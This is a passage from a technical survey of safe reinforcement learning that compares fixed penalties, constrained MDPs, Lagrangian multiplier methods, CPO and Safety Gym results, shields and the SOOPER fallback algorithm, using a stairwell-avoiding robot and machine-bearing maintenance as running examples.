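| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | Fast |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | Fast |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Fast and slow tie |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Slow |

The middle route beats the fast one only if the penalty is above 8, and it beats the slow one only if the penalty is below 4, so no penalty makes it the best choice. If a designer raised the penalty gradually, the robot would spend a full minute beside the stairwell on every trip until the penalty reached 6. Above 6, it would avoid the stairwell entirely and earn 4.

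The best policy for the CMDP is to choose between the fast and slow routes with a coin toss. On average the robot then earns 7 and has a cost of 0.5, so it meets the limit and earns more than it would on the middle route. At a penalty of exactly 6, the coin toss and always taking the fast route both have an average penalised reward of 4, so training on that reward does not favour the coin toss.

The coin toss may not be what the designer had in mind, since the robot still spends a full minute beside the stairwell on half its trips. If the limit has to hold on every trip, the robot should take the middle route. A fixed penalty per minute still can't make that route the best choice, but a penalty on only the time above half a minute can. If that penalty is more than 8 per excess minute, the fast route is worth less than 6, while the middle route keeps its full value.

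The fixed penalty fails because, on a graph of reward against cost, the middle route lies below the straight line from the slow route to the fast one. At the middle route's cost of 0.5, the line is at a reward of 7. If the middle route earned 8, it would lie above the line, and any penalty between 4 and 8 would select it. A designer rarely knows the shape of this graph before training.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against fixed penalties in deep learning. In one of their examples, training adjusts a number x between 0 and π/2, and the goal is to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the correct answer is about 0.52. With any penalty weight below 1, training ends at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. With any weight above 1, it ends at 0, where sin x is well below the limit but cos x is as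 large as possible. The outcome jumps between extremes at a weight of 1, as it does at a penalty of 6 in the route example.

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full runs to find a weight that left a neural network with about half its parameters. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or higher. An algorithm that adjusted the weight during training reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, so the experiment shows only that the search can be long. Both experiments used ordinary classification, so the model's choices,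 unlike a robot's, didn't affect which data it saw next.

Their third objection is about accountability. Anyone can check a limit of 0.5 against the robot's log, but a penalty weight of 5 can't be checked that way, and lowering it to 4 looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, without anyone having to decide openly that this is acceptable. This objection holds even if the designer can find a suitable weight.

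They do recommend penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold. The robot's electricity use is a reasonable example, since no particular amount separates acceptable from unacceptable use. They also note that a model can stay within a limit on its training data but exceed it on new data, which is a problem for penalties too.

### Failures that must never happen

A penalty works much better when the limit is zero. In the route example, a limit of zero allows only the slow route, and the robot chooses that route under any penalty above 6. Even with a penalty of 6,000, the robot still earns 4 because it never incurs the penalty.

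*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. It begins with the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A car that can no longer stop before hitting a pedestrian is outside the kernel, even though it hasn't hit anyone yet.

The proof compares staying inside the kernel with leaving it. A policy that stays inside never incurs the penalty, so its return doesn't depend on the penalty's size. A policy that leaves must fail within some maximum number of steps, T. It can collect only a limited amount of reward before it fails, and it then incurs the penalty p, which is still at least γᵀp after discounting. If p is large enough, leaving is worth less than staying in every state where the agent has the choice. All optimal policies are then safe, and they are also the best safe policies for the original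 task. Increasing the penalty further lowers the values only of states that these policies never enter.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The agent starts in a state from which it can still avoid failure.
- Once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within a fixed time.
- Failure is permanent, although the result extends to recoverable failures if the penalty is larger.
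- The agent finds an exactly optimal policy.

The last assumption is a serious restriction for deep reinforcement learning, where an update for the stairwell can also change the estimates for safe parts of the floor. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

Their result is compatible with the argument against fixed penalties because a limit of zero simply rules out particular moves in particular states. This leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer moves, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. A limit above zero allows the agent some risk, and the best policy may be to take that risk only some of the time, at random.

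Massiani and colleagues show the difference with a two-state example in which the best policy within the limit takes the unsafe action 10% of the time. That policy is optimal only when the penalty is 10, but at that penalty, never taking the unsafe action and always taking it are equally good. They conclude that penalties alone are a poor way to enforce a limit that allows some risk.

A zero limit also requires a completely safe course of action. If the robot's wheels can slip on every route, even the slow one carries some chance of a fall, so no policy can meet the limit. Massiani and colleagues recommend a limit on risk in such cases and expect penalties to make the resulting policies worse. The designer then has to choose an acceptable probability of a fall, even if they would prefer zero.

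### How large the penalty has to be

The theorem shows that a large enough penalty exists, but a designer needs to know how large. We can calculate this directly for the single crossing of the room with the stairwell, where the long route becomes better once the penalty exceeds 7.29. In most tasks, the designer doesn't know the return of every route and has to use a more cautious bound.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a size for the penalty, C. They assume that actions have predictable results, that the reward per step lies between r_min and r_max, and that failure follows within H steps once it becomes unavoidable. After failing, the agent stays in the failed state and receives −C at every step.

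An agent that takes an unsafe action can at best receive r_max for H steps and −C afterwards. Its return is then at most

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe receives at least r_min at every step, so its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). For the safe action to be better in every case, the return from the unsafe action has to be lower than this. Multiplying both sides by (1 − γ) gives

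r_max − γᴴ(r_max + C) < r_min

and solving for C gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The table shows what this means for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. Receiving −C at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure, which is 100C with this discount factor.

| Steps until failure (H) | Charge per step after failure (C) | Equivalent single penalty |
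|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | about 2.3 million |

The difference between the two columns is easy to miss. In most training set-ups, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the designer can apply the penalty only once. Applying the formula's 1.73 once would make the penalty 100 times too small.

The required penalty grows quickly with H because of discounting. With 100 steps until failure, an agent that can no longer avoid failing can still collect up to 63 in discounted reward, while discounting shrinks the penalty to 37% of its size. The bound also assumes that a safe agent might earn nothing. If the robot can always earn at least 0.5 per step without risk, the same derivation lowers the bound from 1.73 to 0.37.

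Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth in an example of a robot on a shelf. They deliberately use a bad reward, which gives the robot −1 per second on the shelf until it reaches the far end and +1 per second while it falls. With the settings they use for their plots, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one second, 39 for three seconds and 295 for five. They advise designers to penalise the earliest event that makes failure certain, which in this example is the robot crossing the edge rather than hitting the floor.

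The size of penalty needed also depends on the task's other rewards. In a simulated satellite task, Massiani and colleagues first gave a reward of 1 only when the satellite was at rest in its target orbit, and any penalty above zero was enough to keep it safe. They then rewarded it for being near the right height at any speed. This let the satellite collect rewards while moving too fast to avoid failure, and the penalty had to rise to 111. A designer who finds that a task needs a very large penalty should therefore check whether the agent can collect rewards on its way to failure.

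Thomas and colleagues based an algorithm on their bound. It learns a model of how the robot's body moves, uses the model to predict 10 steps ahead, and recalculates C from the rewards received so far. On four simulated walking and running tasks, its rewards were similar to or higher than those of several other safe-learning algorithms, and it had far fewer safety violations. It still had some violations, as expected with an imperfect model, especially early in training.

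An appendix to the paper sketches a version of the bound for actions with random results. In it, p is the failure probability below which an action counts as safe, and q is the minimum probability that a dangerous action leads to failure within H steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty can satisfy the bound only if qγᴴ is greater than p. But according to the appendix, q can't be greater than p, so no penalty is large enough. A designer therefore can't use the sketch to size the penalty for a robot whose wheels sometimes slip.

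Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, address randomness directly with what they call the Minmax penalty. They consider tasks without discounting that end either in a safe goal or in an unsafe state. Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest time, on average, that any policy which eventually finishes can take to do so. The controllability K measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. It is 1 when actions have certain results and approaches 0 as chance takes over. The penalty is

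(r_max − r_min) × D/K

or the size of the worst ordinary reward, if that is larger.

The numerator is the most that one policy could gain over another by collecting better rewards along the way. Dividing by K makes the penalty larger when the agent's choices have little effect on the odds. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and the slowest policy takes 20 steps, the penalty is 20 when actions are deterministic (K = 1) and 80 when K is 0.25.

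The formula is useful for finding a penalty large enough to make the best policy safe, but it doesn't always give the smallest such penalty, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as exact. Suppose the robot can reach the stairwell only from the tile beside its dock. Docking from there takes one step and loses at most 1 point, so a penalty of 2 is enough to make docking better than falling, however long the routes elsewhere in the building are.

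An agent can't easily measure D or K, so the researchers' algorithm estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the episode. The robot trained with the estimated penalty collided far less often than one trained with a fixed penalty of 1, and less often than robots trained with CPO or another algorithm designed for CMDPs, both with a cost limit of zero. The robot with the estimated penalty earned lower returns than the others, partly because it took longer routes. The result suggests that a well-sized penalty can work better in practice than an explicit limit that the training algorithm fails to meet. The method covers only harms that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad.

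### What an oversized penalty costs

In theory, a penalty above the threshold can be as large as the designer likes, but an agent that is still learning may do worse with a very large one. When Thomas and colleagues increased the penalty C, their agent had fewer safety violations but took longer to learn to earn rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid world with a lava tile. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. With a neural network, a single fall with a penalty of 10,000 also produces a prediction error far larger than the few points that separate ordinary routes.

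A large penalty may be necessary, however, if the algorithm rewards randomness. Several popular algorithms give the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, which helps it explore. A setting called the temperature controls the size of the bonus. If a safe action is worth Δ more than an unsafe one and the temperature is α, the best policy under this scheme chooses the unsafe action with probability

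1/(1 + e^(Δ/α))

With a difference of 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000 at a temperature of 1 and about 1 in 8 at a temperature of 5. It never reaches zero, however large the difference is.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with the entropy bonus, no finite penalty makes the optimal policy completely safe, but a large enough penalty brings it as close as the designer wants. The penalty has to grow with the temperature. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe, so a designer can remove the remaining risk by having the trained robot always take that action.

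The bonus also improves safety. Near a cliff edge, fewer actions are safe, so a policy rewarded for having many options tends to stay further away. Massiani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum and to hop on one leg, then added random disturbances to their actions. Agents trained at higher temperatures coped with stronger disturbances but did the task less well. At very high temperatures, an agent may not complete the task at all.

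A penalty that applies only above the limit carries less risk of being too large. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, study a penalty proportional to the square of the excess. In the route example, suppose the designer applies this penalty, with weight w, to the robot's average cost. The best policy then takes the fast route on a share 0.5 + 3/w of trips and the slow route on the rest, so the fast share is 60% when w is 30 and 51% when w is 300. As w grows, the robot approaches the ideal coin toss instead of switching entirely to the slow route.

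Wolf and colleagues asked agents to explore a grid world as widely as possible within a safety limit, and raised the penalty weight from 0.005 to 100. Once the weight was large enough for the agent to meet the limit, raising it further hardly changed how widely the agent explored. But training rose from about 2,200 epochs at the lowest weight to about 10,000 at the highest, so an oversized penalty of this kind mainly wastes training time. By contrast, an oversized fixed penalty on every unit of cost would push the robot in the route example onto the slow route.

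### Penalties, hard constraints and blocks in one test

The theorems describe the best policy, which a learning algorithm may not find. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compares a penalty, a strict ban on failure and a partial block on the same maintenance problem. Six machine bearings wear out at different rates, and one crew can service one bearing per time step. Servicing costs 25, each working bearing costs 1 per step to run, and the penalty for a failure ranges from 100 to 10,000.

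They trained two standard algorithms: DQN, which learns the values of actions, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. In one version, they multiplied the failure penalty by 10 during training. In another, they used a mask that blocked the agent from waiting while any working bearing had less than 25% of its life left. They also tested a planner that searched 20 steps ahead and rejected every schedule that included a failure. The table gives the average number of bearings that failed per 8,000-step run when each serviced bearing lasted as long as it had the first time.

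| Method | Penalty 100 | Penalty 5,000 | Penalty 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| DQN, tenfold penalty in training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| DQN with mask | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| PPO, tenfold penalty in training | 5.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| PPO with mask | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Planner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The costs explain some of DQN's failures. A failed bearing no longer costs anything to run, so letting all six fail costs 7,534 plus six penalties. The planner's schedule costs 49,176, so letting every bearing fail is cheaper in total until the penalty reaches about 6,940. The same design error occurs when a step penalty makes it worthwhile for a robot to throw itself down the stairs.

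It does not explain the result at a penalty of 10,000, where DQN had a total cost of 66,856 and would have done better to prevent the failures. Even with a training penalty of 100,000, DQN let most of the bearings fail. Lee and colleagues suggest that discounting is responsible, because failures come hundreds of steps after the agent starts and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces such distant penalties to almost nothing. Discounting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an agent can wait until a bearing is nearly worn out, and by then the penalty is close enough to count almost in full. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 also made little difference. The researchers mention other possible causes, including poor exploration and errors in the neural network's estimates.

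The mask reduced PPO's failures from 5.2 to 2.0 at the lowest penalty, while the tenfold training penalty had almost no effect. But the mask also more than tripled the total cost, from 15,918 to 56,810. It forced the agent to service a bearing but did not specify which one, so the agent could service a healthy bearing while a worn one failed. A fixed rule that always sent the crew to the worn bearing closest to failure had no failures, but it cost 231,336, nearly five times as much as the planner's schedule.

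The planner's perfect record follows from its ban on failure, so it doesn't show that planning is generally better than learning. Lee and colleagues did not test an algorithm designed for CMDPs, and they trained each learning agent only three times. The planner took about 90 minutes per run, compared with about 10 seconds for a trained agent. Both the planner and the mask relied on accurate figures for each bearing's remaining life, which a real factory would have to estimate from vibration sensors.

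## Training under a limit and staying safe while learning

The tests on the machine bearings left out the algorithms designed for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), which set a limit on expected cost. With few states and known transition probabilities, a designer can solve a CMDP without training. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how to write it as a linear program whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. A robot that has to learn from experience needs another approach, most commonly a training algorithm that adjusts the penalty as it goes.

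### A penalty that adjusts itself

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of fixing the fine in advance, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car's collision rate falls to that limit.

The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and training repeats three steps:

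1. The agent acts in the environment and records its rewards r and costs c.
2. The algorithm improves the policy as if the reward at each step were r − λc.
3. The algorithm updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit))

Here η is a step size, and "cost" is the total for an episode or the average total over a batch of episodes. The multiplier rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. It can't go below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price, and notes that adding it to a standard algorithm such as PPO, which gives PPO-Lagrangian, takes few changes to the code.

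Suppose the robot is allowed to spend up to 25 time steps per episode too close to the stairwell. The step size is 0.05, and the multiplier starts at zero.

| Episode | Cost | Cost minus limit | Multiplier during the episode | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 40 | +15 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 10 | −15 | 2.50 | 1.75 |

In the third episode the robot meets the limit exactly, but the multiplier is then at its highest. Training therefore keeps pushing the cost down, and in the fourth episode the robot is much more cautious than it needs to be. The multiplier starts to fall only then. If it falls too far, the robot drifts back towards the stairwell and the cycle starts again.

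### Why the multiplier overshoots

The multiplier equals the step size times the total excess so far, unless it has returned to zero along the way. In the table, the first two episodes exceed the limit by 50 time steps altogether, so the multiplier is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. If a multiplier of 2 would hold the robot at its limit, the robot has to exceed the limit by a net 40 time steps near the stairwell before the algorithm can raise the multiplier from zero and settle on that value.

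A larger step size reduces the excess but makes the swings larger. With η at 0.5, the net excess would be only 4, but the first episode alone would raise the multiplier to 17.5. A smaller step size increases the excess. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that convergence proofs have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy. With such slow updates, the agent may go through many unsafe versions of its policy before the penalty takes full effect.

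Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat, whose standard update responds only to accumulated error. They add a term for the current error and another for how the error is changing, which gives the widely used PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. For example, adding a current-error term of 0.05 times the latest excess to each multiplier in the last column of the table would make them 3.5, 3.25, 2.5 and 1.0. The penalty would then be highest right after the worst episode and would already be falling by the time the robot met its limit. On a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, the standard update made the cost oscillate throughout training, and the PID version damped the oscillations.

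*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference in performance between the PID version and a plain multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports smaller oscillations in simulation. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the multiplier changes after each episode but has a ceiling. The researchers tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and set the ceiling at the highest one that still left the agent with more than 75% of its unpenalised return.

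Some designers want a separate multiplier for each state, so that the penalty can be high near the stairwell and low elsewhere. A neural network then has to supply the multipliers, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this makes the oscillation worse. The network can also carry a high multiplier over from a hazardous state to safe states nearby.

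Even with a perfectly tuned multiplier, training may not settle on one good policy. In the example with three routes between two offices, the multiplier would hover around 6, and the robot would keep switching between the fast route and the slow one. Its average cost over training would be close to the limit, but the final policy would take only one of those routes. The designer would have to keep both policies and choose between them at random for each trip.

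### Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, that was meant to keep the agent close to its limit at every update, not only at the end. It builds on TRPO, which restricts each update to a small range of policy changes called the trust region. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) explains that CPO considers only the safe policies in that region. CPO calculates the penalty weight from scratch at each update, so old violations don't carry over into it.

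The theory behind CPO bounds how far expected cost can exceed the limit after one small update. In practice, the algorithm estimates costs from a sample of episodes and approximates the boundary of the safe region, and errors in either can lead it to choose an update that breaks the limit.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) tested CPO on Safety Gym, a new set of simulated tasks. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases, forbidden areas and moving objects. Combining the three tasks with three kinds of robot and two difficulty levels with hazards gives 18 environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe path.

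The table shows the averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO with no limit scores 1 on each measure.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

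The two simple Lagrangian methods, which use an adjustable penalty, came close to meeting the limit, while CPO removed less than half of the excess cost. OpenAI called this surprising because it overturned an earlier result. Ray and colleagues had decided in advance to rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it, and the ranking depends on that rule. CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, so someone who regarded the limit as a rough target might prefer it.

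Even the Lagrangian methods, which finished close to the limit, averaged about a quarter of the unconstrained agent's cost over all of training. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting this average because it includes the harm the agent does while it learns.

### Newer methods and their results

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that many newer papers use. Their results are still hard to compare because researchers choose different tasks and limits.

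One approach is to give the agent a reason to stay inside the limit before it breaks it. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called IP3O. Let x be the estimated cost minus the limit. Above the limit, the penalty is proportional to x. Below it, the penalty becomes a bonus:

α(1 − e^(x/α)), for x < 0

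With α at 0.5, the bonus is about 0.32 when the cost is 0.5 below the limit, and about 0.49 when it is 2 below. The bonus cannot exceed 0.5, so the agent gains almost nothing extra from extreme caution. Hazra and colleagues illustrate the danger of an unlimited bonus with a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If the bonus for staying dry is too large, the robot keeps so far from the water that it never reaches the rock.

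In tests on several benchmarks with a cost limit of 25, IP3O had the lowest violations overall in two of the three groups of tasks. It came slightly behind the best method on Safety-Gymnasium, where α was set to 0.1. At that setting, the agents earned more reward but often broke the limit, so the designer still has to tune α by hand.

Hazra and colleagues also state that, with a large enough penalty weight, IP3O has the same best policy as the original problem. The bonus makes this doubtful. Suppose each extra unit of cost earns the agent 1 point of reward, the penalty weight is 2 and α is 0.5. The agent then does best about 0.35 units below the limit, because any closer to the limit, the bonus for reducing the cost exceeds the reward lost. A designer may well want this small safety margin.

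*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty that starts to rise as the agent approaches the limit. With a simulated two-legged runner and a cost limit of 450, the method averaged a cost of 432, with a 95% confidence interval of ±16 over six training runs. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 515 ± 294, so some of its runs were probably well below the limit and others far above it. The new method also had a higher average return, 3,747 against 3,303.

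*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) moves the policy towards the limit in stages instead of in one update. At each stage, the algorithm computes slightly safer action probabilities, whether or not a neural network can represent them, and then trains the network to imitate them. Mattick and colleagues prove that methods of this kind converge to the safe set, and they report that even their simplest version matches or beats highly tuned alternatives. They find the greatest gain in stability early in training, before the agent has learned where the limit lies. But the proof covers only where training ends up, so the agent can still do harm during training.

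*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, an algorithm that also aims to control the cost incurred during data collection. It is off-policy, so it reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy and needs fewer new episodes. Earlier algorithms of this type tended to underestimate costs and to explore without regard to them.

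COX-Q changes how the agent explores. While the estimated cost is below the limit, the agent tries actions that may bring more reward. Once the estimate exceeds the limit, the agent looks for a change to its action that should lower the cost without lowering the reward. It also makes a smaller change if the full one would take the expected cost over the limit. To counter underestimating the cost, COX-Q uses several cost estimators and, in some tasks, discards their lowest predictions.

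Li and colleagues compared it with four other methods in three simulated traffic scenarios. The table shows total results over 6,000 test episodes and over training. Unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road.

| Method | Collisions in tests | Timeouts in tests | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 709 | 0 | 14,179 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
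| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

SAC, CAL and ORAC are also off-policy methods. COX-Q had the fewest collisions in the tests, and it did not avoid them by waiting until time ran out, as ORAC often did. CAL had fewer unsafe events than COX-Q in training. These differences are uncertain because the researchers trained each method only once per scenario. The best policy still crashed in about one test episode in 45.

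The training figures leave out the first 5,120 steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q doesn't control costs effectively early in training, when its cost estimates are poor. In robot navigation tasks, where costs are rare, the agent underestimated them early on and exceeded its limit. The new exploration method made little difference in these tasks, and Li and colleagues conclude that poor cost estimates were the main obstacle.

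In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) consider tasks in which no constraint violation is acceptable. They find that existing methods without a model of the environment often either fail to get close to zero violations or become too cautious. Their algorithm reserves part of each update for reducing violations and uses the rest to increase reward.

### Harm during learning

If a robot falls down the stairs every day for three months and then never falls again, its final policy meets any limit on falls, but the earlier falls still matter to the caretaker who has to carry it back up. When the penalty's multiplier starts at zero, the first episodes are the least protected, because no penalty applies until the robot has broken the limit.

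Average cost also doesn't show how bad the worst episodes are. In one of the *Saute RL* tests, a simulated car trained with a PID multiplier had an average cost of 13.72 per episode, but its cost at the 99th percentile was 83. Sauté, the paper's method, adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state so that the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. It reduced the average cost to 0.22 and the 99th percentile to zero, with only a small loss of reward. The remaining cost must therefore have come from at most 1% of episodes, which averaged at least 22 each.

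A policy that rarely breaks the limit gives the algorithm few examples of what to avoid. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent's estimate of which states are safe can become less accurate as violations become a smaller share of its data. They address this by training a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the main one. This method gave the lowest violations on the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. It is reasonable in a simulator but would be dangerous in a real car, because the second policy breaks the limit on purpose.

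### Shields, human blocking and fallback policies

An agent that must avoid harm from its first day needs protection that doesn't depend on what it has learned, such as a shield. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a filter between its policy and its controls, which keeps the car a minimum distance from other vehicles. If a command would overload a robot arm's motors, a safety layer can replace it with the nearest command that wouldn't. When a single overload could ruin the motors, this is much better than a limit on average overload.

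A shield that replaces an action also needs a good substitute. Ray and colleagues warn that methods that substitute the nearest safe action can be sensitive to how the designer describes the actions. For example, the nearest safe action may be to slow down if a command consists of a speed and a steering angle, but to swerve if it consists of separate speeds for the left and right wheels.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Learn With Imagination* that engineers commonly use such filters to prevent violations during training. Simpler protections can work for some machines. OpenAI mentions a factory robot arm that shuts down whenever a person comes too close, or that works behind a barrier. These protections are harder to arrange for a robot that has to move among people.

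A person can also watch the agent and block its unsafe actions. This requires no formal description of the danger, but the person must recognise the danger and react in time, and nobody could check every command of a race car that acts 60 times a second. Human blocking also protects the agent only while the person is there, and doesn't ensure that the agent acts safely afterwards.

Blocking an action can't help the robot sliding down a wet ramp, because it needs a series of good decisions to get back to level ground. A fallback policy, also called a backup policy, can supply them. The agent follows its own policy while that seems safe and switches to the fallback when it doesn't.

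Researchers have made this idea work under assumptions that are sometimes demanding. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, MASE, that requires an emergency stop able to in effect stop time in any state. Another, SAILR, ends the training episode whenever the backup policy takes over. Its guarantee that the agent will eventually perform well depends on these interruptions becoming rare, but the theory doesn't establish when they will.

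### SOOPER

Wendl and colleagues developed SOOPER, an algorithm that uses a prior policy as a fallback, both to keep the agent safe and to help it learn. The agent starts with this prior policy, which is safe but not very good at the task. The designer might train it in a simulator or on recordings of past behaviour. The agent also has a model that predicts the effects of its actions and how uncertain each prediction is.

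Before each action, SOOPER estimates the cost the agent would incur by taking that action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. The algorithm makes this estimate deliberately pessimistic by adding extra cost wherever the model is uncertain. A move into an unfamiliar corridor therefore gets a higher estimate than the same move in a familiar one.

SOOPER then adds the cost the agent has already incurred in the episode. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action it had chosen. Otherwise it follows the prior policy. Suppose costs aren't discounted, the limit is 10, the robot has incurred a cost of 4, and the model predicts a further cost of 3. In a familiar corridor, where SOOPER adds 1 for uncertainty, the total is 8 and the robot takes its chosen action. In an unfamiliar one, where it adds 5, the total is 12 and the robot follows the prior policy.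 Because the check includes the cost of finishing the episode with the prior policy, the robot should always have a way to finish within the limit.

An agent that kept handing control to its cautious prior policy might never improve, so SOOPER also trains the agent's own policy inside the model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the agent does something that would trigger the prior policy in reality. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If the prior policy would earn 4 and the agent can find a safe course that earns 7, the agent learns to take that course instead of triggering the prior policy.

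In this simulated training, the agent also gets a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, although the same uncertainty restrains it when it acts in real episodes. After each real episode, the algorithm adds the new data to the model, which makes the model more certain. The penalty for uncertainty then shrinks, so the agent can safely go further before the prior policy takes over.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. They also prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero as it learns. The proofs rest on several assumptions:

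- The prior policy meets the limit under every version of the environment that the designer considers plausible at the start.
- The true environment is one of those versions, and the model's uncertainty is wide enough to include it throughout training.
- Similar actions in similar states have similar results, and the designer knows how quickly the results can change.
- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution or something close to it.
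- The agent can start again after each episode.

The guarantee covers only expected cost. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular states and agents that learn without resets to future work. The working version also differs from the theory. It measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, and they could all be wrong in the same way.

The experiments support the method despite that gap. On five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the prior policy under slightly wrong physics and then let each algorithm continue under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five, and it earned at least as much reward as any other algorithm that stayed within the limit. It also met the limit in a task where the agent saw only small greyscale images.

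The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator, and the real car's controls and position tracking had delays. Over five runs, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as the prior policy while keeping its cost within the limit during training. This is better evidence of safe learning than a simulation alone, although driving a small car around tyres is very different from operating a robot around people.

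### The prior knowledge behind the guarantees

A Lagrangian method needs only a cost signal and a limit, but it doesn't protect the agent at the start of training. Every method here that does protect the agent from the start relies on outside knowledge. A shield relies on a correct account of the danger, human blocking on the person's judgement, and SOOPER mainly on the prior policy.

That knowledge can take a lot of data to acquire. In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy on two million recorded steps of a simulated robot. To do the same with a real robot, someone would first have to record that much behaviour without causing the harm they wanted to prevent. A simulator avoids this problem if it is accurate enough that a policy that is safe in simulation is also safe on the real robot. An animal's inborn reflexes play a similar role to the prior policy, because they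 let it freeze or flee before it has learned which things are dangerous.

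## Keeping a learned avoidance from fading

Once a robot has learned to avoid a stairwell, it stops falling, and its training data soon contain only safe trips. An animal in this position often keeps avoiding the danger, but a neural-network agent can forget it and start falling again.

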